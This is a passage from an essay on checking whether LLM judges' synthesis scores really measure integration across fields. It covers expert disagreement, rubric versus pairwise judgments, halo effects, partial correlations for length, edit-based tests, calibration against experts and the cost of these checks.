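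The researchers tested whether the scoring criteria had caused the preference by removing the criteria and asking judges from two model families to choose the better analysis. The judges chose the pipeline's version 96.2% of the time. The researchers conclude that the bias is built into the judges.

The experiment shows that the judges' preference doesn't depend on the rubric, but it can't show that the preference is a mistake, because near-unanimous judges might be right. The argument that it is a mistake rests on the four experts, three of whom expressed a preference. If experts in general shared the judges' 96.2% preference, the chance that no more than one of three would favour the pipeline is only about 0.4%. If 75% of experts favoured it, the chance would be about 16%. The sample is therefore good evidence that experts are less enthusiastic than the judges, but weak evidence that most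 of them dislike the pipeline's work. Even the first conclusion needs some care, because the 96.2% counts individual comparisons, while each expert gave an overall view.

The right standard for scoring an answer also depends on whom the analysis is for. Answer C's best point about the sea wall, an example of assumption excavation, is that the town wrongly assumes the number of houses at risk will stay at 100. A coastal planner might call this obvious, but the town council may never have thought of it, and it changes the decision. A planner who gave answer C a low mark for telling planners nothing new would be applying a standard that is reasonable for a planning journal but wrong for advice to a council.

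The experts' complaint undermines the use of a high synthesis score as a measure of insight for specialists, which is how readers of a research benchmark might well interpret it. Some high scores may still be justified, since a synthesis needn't be novel. Evaluators could avoid some of the confusion by naming the intended reader in the rubric and asking about novelty separately.

### Two experts, three syntheses

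In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what experts think of model-written synthesis. They started with a published review of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Researchers had already classified every article by hand, so the experts could check the models' work unusually well.

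Three tools received all 102 articles and wrote a critical synthesis organised around ten themes. The tools were Google's NotebookLM, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5. Two experts rated every theme from 1 to 5 on five criteria without knowing which tool had written it, for a total of 300 ratings. Expert A was the lead author of the original review. Expert B studied severe storms but had not worked on the review. The table gives their average ratings for accuracy and insight, and for all five criteria together:

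| Tool | A: accuracy | A: insight | A: all | B: accuracy | B: insight | B: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.68 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.78 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.34 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.92 |
| Claude | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.32 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.82 |

Both experts rated every tool higher for accuracy than for insight, but they disagreed about which synthesis was best. Expert A ranked Claude clearly first and Codex last. Expert B ranked Codex first, but B's highest and lowest averages were only 0.14 points apart, which is effectively no difference. A judge that ranked Claude first would agree with Expert A, but Expert B's scores would give that ranking little support.

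Expert B called the texts "fine, but quite uninsightful". Al Kalbani and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may be partly to blame. The prompt required a source and page number for every claim and warned against unsupported statements, but it did not reward justified interpretation. Under those rules, a system does best by reporting what the articles say, as it would under a rubric with no synthesis criterion. In addition, the themes already pointed to several problems that the original review had found, so the tools only had to discuss them.

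A judge without subject knowledge could miss some of the failures. A central debate about the Spanish plume concerns where its air comes from, and none of the three tools recognised that Spain lies on the path of air travelling from Africa, a simple geographical fact that bears on this meteorological question. One synthesis also described the plume as warm and moist, as several of the articles do, but the plume was originally defined as warm, dry air above a moist layer. A judge that checked the claim against those articles would have marked it as supported.

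The number of articles cited did not reliably predict the experts' ratings. Claude cited 79, NotebookLM 41 and Codex 27. Expert A ranked them in that order, but expert B ranked Codex first. The ratings may already be out of date because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have since replaced the models in Codex and Claude Code, though the age of the models has less to do with the disagreement between the experts.

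### Scores and choices from the same lawyers

Expert A's scores for the three tools averaged 3.78, and expert B's averaged 2.84. Part of their disagreement could be that B is a stricter marker. Asking experts to choose between two texts avoids this problem, because a strict expert and a lenient one can still make the same choice.

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers tried both methods on the same material. The study used 30 tasks of the sort that large law firms handle, such as analysing a court order or redrafting a clause in a client's favour. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work at three levels of quality for each task. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience confirmed that the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work.

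Practising lawyers then supplied 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices between pairs. The researchers checked how well each method recovered the intended order of quality:

| Measure | Rubric scores | Choices between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation for each task | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Individual judgments that favoured the better version | 54.2% | 66.9% |

A single choice was right only about two times in three, but each task had around 51 choices, enough for most of the mistakes to cancel out. Individual rubric scores did little better than chance, and combining them didn't help much. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring with the rubric. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when language models did the grading.

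This is a striking result against rubrics, especially since legal experts wrote these and other experts reviewed them. But there may be a less damaging explanation. All three versions came from one model working with the same documents, so they may have shared many facts and met many of the same criteria. They could have differed mainly in the quality of the overall argument, which a list of small items easily misses. A rubric might do better at comparing systems that find different facts.

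That explanation would still count against scoring synthesis with a list of rubric items. If answers B and C contained the same facts but only C combined them, the two would get the same score on most items in an ordinary rubric, although an expert who read them side by side would probably see the difference.

Direct comparison doesn't improve the standard that a grader applies. The judges in the novelty study preferred model-written questions more strongly when they compared them directly, and the 96.2% preference for structured analysis also came from direct comparisons. Choosing between two options seems to bring out whatever the grader values, which is likely to be legal quality for lawyers assessing legal work but may be a clear list of assumptions for a model judge. Yang and colleagues used their prompts to define in advance which version was better, so their judges' success shows that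 they could detect that difference. It doesn't show that they would agree with lawyers about every other difference.

### Who is an expert when a question spans fields?

Most of these studies avoid this question by having experts assess work in their own subject. *DEER* matched experts to the topic of each report, DeepScholar-Bench used computer scientists to assess computer science, and the Spanish plume syntheses went to two weather specialists. The teachers in Stafford and colleagues' study did assess work from other disciplines, and English teachers were overrepresented in the group. An English teacher may well struggle to tell whether a mechanical engineering student has connected two ideas properly, which could be another reason for the teachers' low agreement.

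The sea wall question needs at least an engineer and an economist, and they might score the three answers like this:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Economist | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Average | 5.5 | 3.5 | 8 |

The engineer likes answer A's calculations and objects to answer B's mistake about storms, while the economist marks A down for ignoring new construction. Both may be right about their own field, even though their scores correlate at only 0.18, which an evaluator would normally treat as a sign of careless rating or a vague criterion. More training in the rubric might raise the correlation by persuading them to ignore what they know.

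Averaging the experts' scores correctly puts C first, but it hides why they disagree over A. It can also make the judge look better than it is. A judge that gave A a 5.5 would match the average exactly while differing from each expert by 2.5 points. Evaluators should therefore report the judge's agreement with each expert as well as with the average.

Neither the engineer nor the economist is fully qualified to assess the connection. The engineer can confirm that a storm has a 0.5% chance of overtopping the wall, and the economist can confirm that people will build behind it, but combining the two falls outside both fields. A coastal planner who uses both fields would be a better choice, but for many combinations of fields such a person is hard to find, and may be so used to the connection that they give no credit for it. If the account in *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* is right, specialists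 from the separate fields should be less likely to dismiss the connection as obvious, because each knows only half of it.

When no expert knows both fields, a specialist from each can first check the claims in their own field without seeing the other's verdict. They then apply the dependence test together, asking whether the recommendation would still hold if either field's contribution were removed. The engineer can explain what changes if there are 300 houses instead of 100, and the economist can say whether 300 is plausible. Their joint verdict can't be used to measure agreement between experts because they didn't reach it independently, but it is a better standard for evaluating the judge than an average of two partial verdicts.

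The town council can also help with the assessment. Its members can't verify the flood estimate, but they know better than either specialist whether the answer told them something they needed to know.

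## Checking whether a synthesis score measures a separate ability

A score has construct validity to the degree that it measures the quality it is named for. A judge's agreement with experts on overall quality is weak evidence that its synthesis score has construct validity. Suppose the experts' overall rating is the sum of five independent, equally weighted qualities, one of which is synthesis. A judge that rates the other four perfectly and gives synthesis a random score with the same spread would still correlate with the experts at 4/5, or 0.80. The highest correlation for the judges in *DEER* was 0.73.

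*ValueBlindBench* (2026) tests judges of investment arguments before anyone knows the returns. Zhu (2026) reports in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that it shows overall agreement can pass a threshold while claims about separate qualities fail.

### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Of the benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. In 61.2% of cases, the target was a composite of several abilities. Exact matching with a correct answer contributed to the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks, and judges contributed in 17.1%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and about half presented evidence of construct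 validity. The deep-research benchmarks are newer than those reviewed and rely far more on judges.

Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a composite ability separately. For synthesis, that means giving one score for whether each field's facts are right and another for whether the conclusion uses them together. They also recommend controlling for unrelated skills and checking whether failures coincide with some other feature of the answers. For example, if most of the reports that fail a synthesis criterion are short, the criterion may be measuring length.

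Another recommendation is to compare a benchmark with existing tests. Its scores should correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities (convergent validity) and less with scores on tests of different ones (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tried this with 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Model rankings often correlated as strongly between capability benchmarks for different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, as between those for the same ability. The rankings from one social bias benchmark were more similar to those from the reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks.

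In some cases, benchmarks with the same format correlated more strongly than benchmarks that measured the same ability. The criteria in a rubric usually share a format and a judge, so some of the correlation between them may come from that alone. A harder test would compare systems' synthesis scores on reports with their results on questions that require knowledge of several fields and have answers a program can check.

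### One impression, several scores

A grader who likes a report may score it highly on every criterion, including ones it doesn't meet. This is called the halo effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites studies of it in human raters from as early as 1920. A judge that finds answer B clear and well organised might raise B's synthesis score without checking whether the three paragraphs affect one another.

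Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested how judges use a rubric on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues measured how well the five scores predicted that verdict:

o = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + b₃f₃ + b₄f₄ + b₅f₅ + e

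Here o is the overall verdict, f₁ to f₅ are the scores on the criteria, b₀ is a constant, b₁ to b₅ are weights fitted to the data, and e is whatever the criteria leave unexplained. On average, about 55% of the variance in the verdicts was unexplained, but the judges differed widely:

| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
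| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

The figures in the table come from a more flexible version of the formula that lets criteria interact, but they probably still overstate how far the judges ignored the rubric. The instructions told judges to decide how much each criterion should count for each task, and a single formula for all tasks treats that variation as unexplained. The software also failed to extract between 8% and 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores, depending on the setting, and entered "no preference" instead. However, it failed on only 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's scores, and a quarter of that judge's variance was still unexplained.

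Scores on different criteria were also correlated. In one setting, the rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, even though an answer can easily be complete without being concise. Some of this correlation may reflect real differences in ability, because the models in that setting ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and a much stronger model tends to be better at most things. A halo effect, in which a single impression shapes every score, can't be the whole explanation either, since it would have made the overall verdict easy to predict from the criteria scores.

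Arena-Hard Auto then converts the verdicts into ratings using a method similar to chess's Elo system, which turns wins and losses into one number per player. After the conversion, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. The ratings don't show how badly the criteria explained individual verdicts, or any circular preferences, where a judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A ranking based on hundreds of verdicts can still be correct, but its stability doesn't show which quality produced it.

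### What later work confirms

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* found a milder overlap. Correlations between its five criteria ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 over 210 attempts and averaged about 0.60. The paper interprets this to mean that the rubric probably measures two or three underlying qualities instead of five.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, casts doubt on treating such correlations as proof of halo. Twelve judges graded 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. Their scores on different criteria correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, but human graders' scores did much the same, because good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli therefore estimated each essay's quality, removed the part of every score that it predicted, and measured the correlation in what remained:

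| Essay set | Median judge | Two trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The judges showed no more halo than the people did. An earlier comparison in the same study had suggested that they showed more, and the values depend heavily on how the statistical model is set up, so Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. There is clearer evidence that grading each criterion in a separate request reduces halo. In a test of six cheaper judges, it cut the median remaining correlation from 0.31 to 0.16.

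Zhu responds to a different part of the argument, the use of Cronbach's alpha in Feuer and colleagues' index of validity. Alpha measures how consistently a set of scores moves together. Zhu calculated a close relative of alpha for a judge that had graded 180 short science answers against checklists. This statistic was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for verdicts with no errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing how much the answers differed in quality moved the statistic from 0.01 to 0.68.

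Such a statistic therefore describes the answers as much as the judge. Zhu accepts that Feuer and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing judges on the same benchmark, though clustered errors can still raise alpha. The criticism doesn't apply to the 55% figure, but that figure comes from one benchmark and four judges that are now old.

### Comparing the score with expert ratings of integration

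The most direct check is to have experts rate integration separately from other qualities, such as coverage, and see which ratings correlate most strongly with the judge's synthesis score. A correlation of 0.6 with integration and 0.3 with coverage, for example, would be a good result. If both correlations were 0.6, the judge might only be counting the fields an answer mentions.

Experts often disagree about integration, which limits how strongly a judge's scores can correlate with one expert's ratings. If two equally reliable experts' ratings correlate at r, even a perfect judge's scores would be expected to correlate with either expert's ratings at only √r. For r = 0.5, that is about 0.71, so a correlation of 0.6 would be a good result.

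Psychologists have tried to measure a similar quality, called "integrative complexity". It has two parts, differentiation (recognising several perspectives) and integration (showing how they connect). These resemble juxtaposition and synthesis, although the perspectives can belong to one field. *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* (2019) describes a model that scores texts for integrative complexity. On the official test for human scorers, the model's F1 was almost 25% higher than that of earlier automatic methods.

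Evaluators can also check a synthesis score against an outside result. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses automated complexity scores to study forecasters' written reasons, and cites earlier work in which such scores correlated with forecast accuracy. Learning whether a sea wall was a mistake can take decades, so evaluators could use shorter-term forecasts that depend on several fields.

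### Holding length and coverage fixed

Longer reports may get higher synthesis scores from judges and experts alike, which would make the two agree even if the judge couldn't recognise synthesis. A partial correlation removes the part of the agreement that length can explain:

r(JE, with L fixed) = (r_JE − r_JL × r_EL) / √((1 − r_JL²)(1 − r_EL²))

J is the judge's synthesis score, E is the experts' rating of integration, L is length, and each r is the correlation between two of them. Here are two judges that agree equally well with the experts before the adjustment:

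| | r_JE | r_JL | r_EL | r_JE with length fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good result | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Bad result | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

Regression can hold length and coverage fixed together. An answer can't combine two fields without mentioning both, so part of the link between coverage and synthesis is legitimate, and a moderate fall in the correlation is not a concern. If the correlation falls almost to zero, the score adds little information beyond a word count and a list of topics.

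Boix Mansilla and colleagues made a similar adjustment, controlling for essay length when they tested whether students' year of study predicted the integration scores given by human raters. The proposal here is to control for both length and coverage when analyzing a judge's synthesis score.

### Editing the answers

Changing one feature of an answer at a time can show what affects a judge's score, which correlations can't. Ji and colleagues used style rewrites this way in SciStyleBench. Two edits are especially useful for synthesis. One adds linking phrases without content, and the other removes one field's contribution while leaving everything else in place.

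In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made similar edits to financial research reports. Deleting content lowered the scores for the analytical questions it had answered, and padding did not detectably raise scores. Scores should respond this way, but the rubric measured completeness. Padding could still raise a synthesis score, because general linking phrases are easier to mistake for synthesis than for a missing figure.

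In *Super Research*, Dong, You and colleagues (2026) argue that judges who compare one report with another often miss deep reasoning. They instead map a report's claims onto an expert-checked graph of facts and insights. One of their measures requires an unbroken chain of citations from each conclusion back to the facts, so removing a fact that supports a conclusion should lower that score. Small edits to a very long report may not change a coarse score, so the test should remove material that the conclusion depends on.

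The edited text should also remain plausible. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) gives an example in which the edit removes the strongest findings from a research summary about inflammation in mice, so the summary moves straight to the remaining uncertainty. A judge has to notice the missing evidence without any cue from the wording.

For answers B and C, the evaluator would again start by correcting B's mistake about storms. To test the effect of linking phrases, the evaluator would add "taken together, these perspectives inform one another" to each answer. The evaluator would then remove the economics by deleting B's economics paragraph and C's forecast that 100 houses will become 300, leaving both recommendations unchanged. This deletion weakens the case for C's buyout, because the wall is cheaper with 100 houses, but B's "balanced, phased strategy" has as much support as before.

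Made-up synthesis scores out of 10 illustrate a good and a bad result:

| Version | Good judge: B | Good judge: C | Bad judge: B | Bad judge: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Linking phrases added | 2 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Economics removed | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The good judge gives no extra points for the phrases. Removing the economics lowers its score for C by 6 points and doesn't change its score for B. The bad judge gives B 2 extra points for the phrases. Removing the economics lowers its score for B by 2 points and for C by only 1, as we would expect if it were counting fields. Subtracting B's loss from C's gives a simple measure of sensitivity to synthesis, which is 6 for the good judge and −1 for the bad one.

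C might also lose points because its figures now contradict its recommendation. The evaluator can rule this out by scoring another version that recommends the wall. That answer is coherent, but its conclusion no longer depends on the economics, so its synthesis score should still be low. To see how much of the loss came from length, the evaluator can delete an equally long passage that has no bearing on the recommendation.

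*MAWILE* (2026), a tool for testing judges, automates part of this work. It edits questions and answers and flags cases where a judge does not lower its score after a confirmed loss of quality. In one demonstration, DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed every formatting error but was much better at noticing unmet requirements, so a judge that passes one editing test may fail another.

The removal edit applies the dependence test to a judge. Wang and colleagues tried similar edits on a completeness score, but using the pair of edits to test a cross-domain synthesis score is still a proposal.

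### Repeating the grading with other judges

The remaining check is to have other judges grade the same reports. *PReMISE* (2026) separates three kinds of stability: agreement between judge models, agreement between repeated runs of one model, and agreement when the rubric is reworded without changing its meaning. A good result is high agreement on all three. If a judge gives consistent scores across runs but disagrees with other judges or changes its scores when the rubric is reworded, the scores depend more on that judge than on the reports.

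Evaluators should calculate agreement separately for the synthesis criterion. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that no model was acceptably consistent on every criterion. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared two judges on deep-research reports, the judges disagreed on 27.9% of criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of criteria about depth or listing items. Synthesis is probably closer to critical analysis than to either of those.

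Even high agreement between judges can be misleading. In *RubricAtlas*, the two judges agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71. When the first author, a finance graduate student, independently ruled on 300 decisions of the same kind, the author's kappa with the two judges was only 0.49 and 0.43. One person's verdicts are a limited standard, but the gap suggests that judges can share mistakes.

Repeating one judge's grading helps even less. In Sunkavalli's study, one or two runs were enough for a stable score, but on three of four sets of English essays, even the best judge's scores differed more from a trained rater's than a second trained rater's did.

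### Calibrating a judge against experts

If a judge fails these checks, an evaluator can try to calibrate it to match expert verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric*, a free software framework, can show the judge graded examples, balanced between "met" and "not met". On student answers in college chemistry, five examples raised agreement with human graders from 78.0% to 80.7% of 819 verdicts. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong.

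The examples don't help every judge model. On chatbot conversations, removing them lowered accuracy for two models by 0.6 and 2.7 points but raised it by 2.1 points for a third. *Autorubric* also allows the verdict "cannot assess", which could be useful when a judge doesn't know enough to tell whether a connection is sound. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that consistency "cannot establish construct validity".

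In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) begin by identifying what experts look for. They interview senior specialists about actual AI answers and ask what would have changed their assessment. They turn the recurring reasons into written standards, then have other experts apply those standards independently. The standards pass if the experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, is at least 0.67. The researchers then adjust the judge, without changing the standards, until it matches the experts, aiming for an F1 above 0.70 on held-out answers.

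On AI answers about the news, the method mostly met both thresholds:

| What the experts and the judge assessed | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutrality | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to design their own judges of source quality, without giving them expert standards or labelled answers. In identifying bad sources, the calibrated judge reached a kappa of 0.79 with the experts, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for the agents' judges. The difference can't be attributed to the expert standards alone, because the calibrated judge also had labelled answers and many more rounds of adjustment.

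The calibrated judge did less well on whole answers, where its scores for overall sourcing correlated with the experts' at only 0.37. That matters for synthesis because the grader has to follow a connection through an entire report, while the type of a source is usually easy to look up. The interview method still suits the problem well, since asking an engineer and an economist what would change their recommendation for the sea wall should reveal the link that needs to be named in the criterion.

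### What the checks cost

A modest programme might use 60 reports. If two experts each spend half an hour rating a report, that takes 60 hours. If every report has two edits and a specialist spends 15 minutes checking each edit, the checking takes another 30 hours. Grading 20 criteria separately with four judges and three wordings of the rubric takes 60 × 20 × 4 × 3 = 14,400 requests.

| Check | Published work so far | Cost in this example |
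|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings of integration | Done for integrative complexity; proposed for cross-domain synthesis | 60 expert hours |
| Length and coverage held fixed | Length only, with human scores; proposed for judges | Little beyond the expert ratings |
| Linking phrases added | Padding tested on completeness; proposed for synthesis | 15 specialist hours |
| One field removed | Deletions tested on completeness; proposed for synthesis | 15 specialist hours |
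| Other judges | Done for many rubrics, including ones with analysis criteria | 14,400 requests |

Cheaper judges can reduce the last item. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, Gemini 3 Flash cost five to six times less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ranked the three research systems in the same order. Calibration takes much longer if it starts from interviews, which took Goldfarb and colleagues several hundred hours across all their subjects.

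Changing the judge can also make old results unreliable. All five version changes in Sunkavalli's study shifted the average score, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Regrading the same 20 essays could detect four of the five shifts with high probability.

It makes sense to start with the edits, because if a judge raises answer B's score for an empty phrase, the evaluator can rewrite the criterion before paying experts to rate 60 reports.
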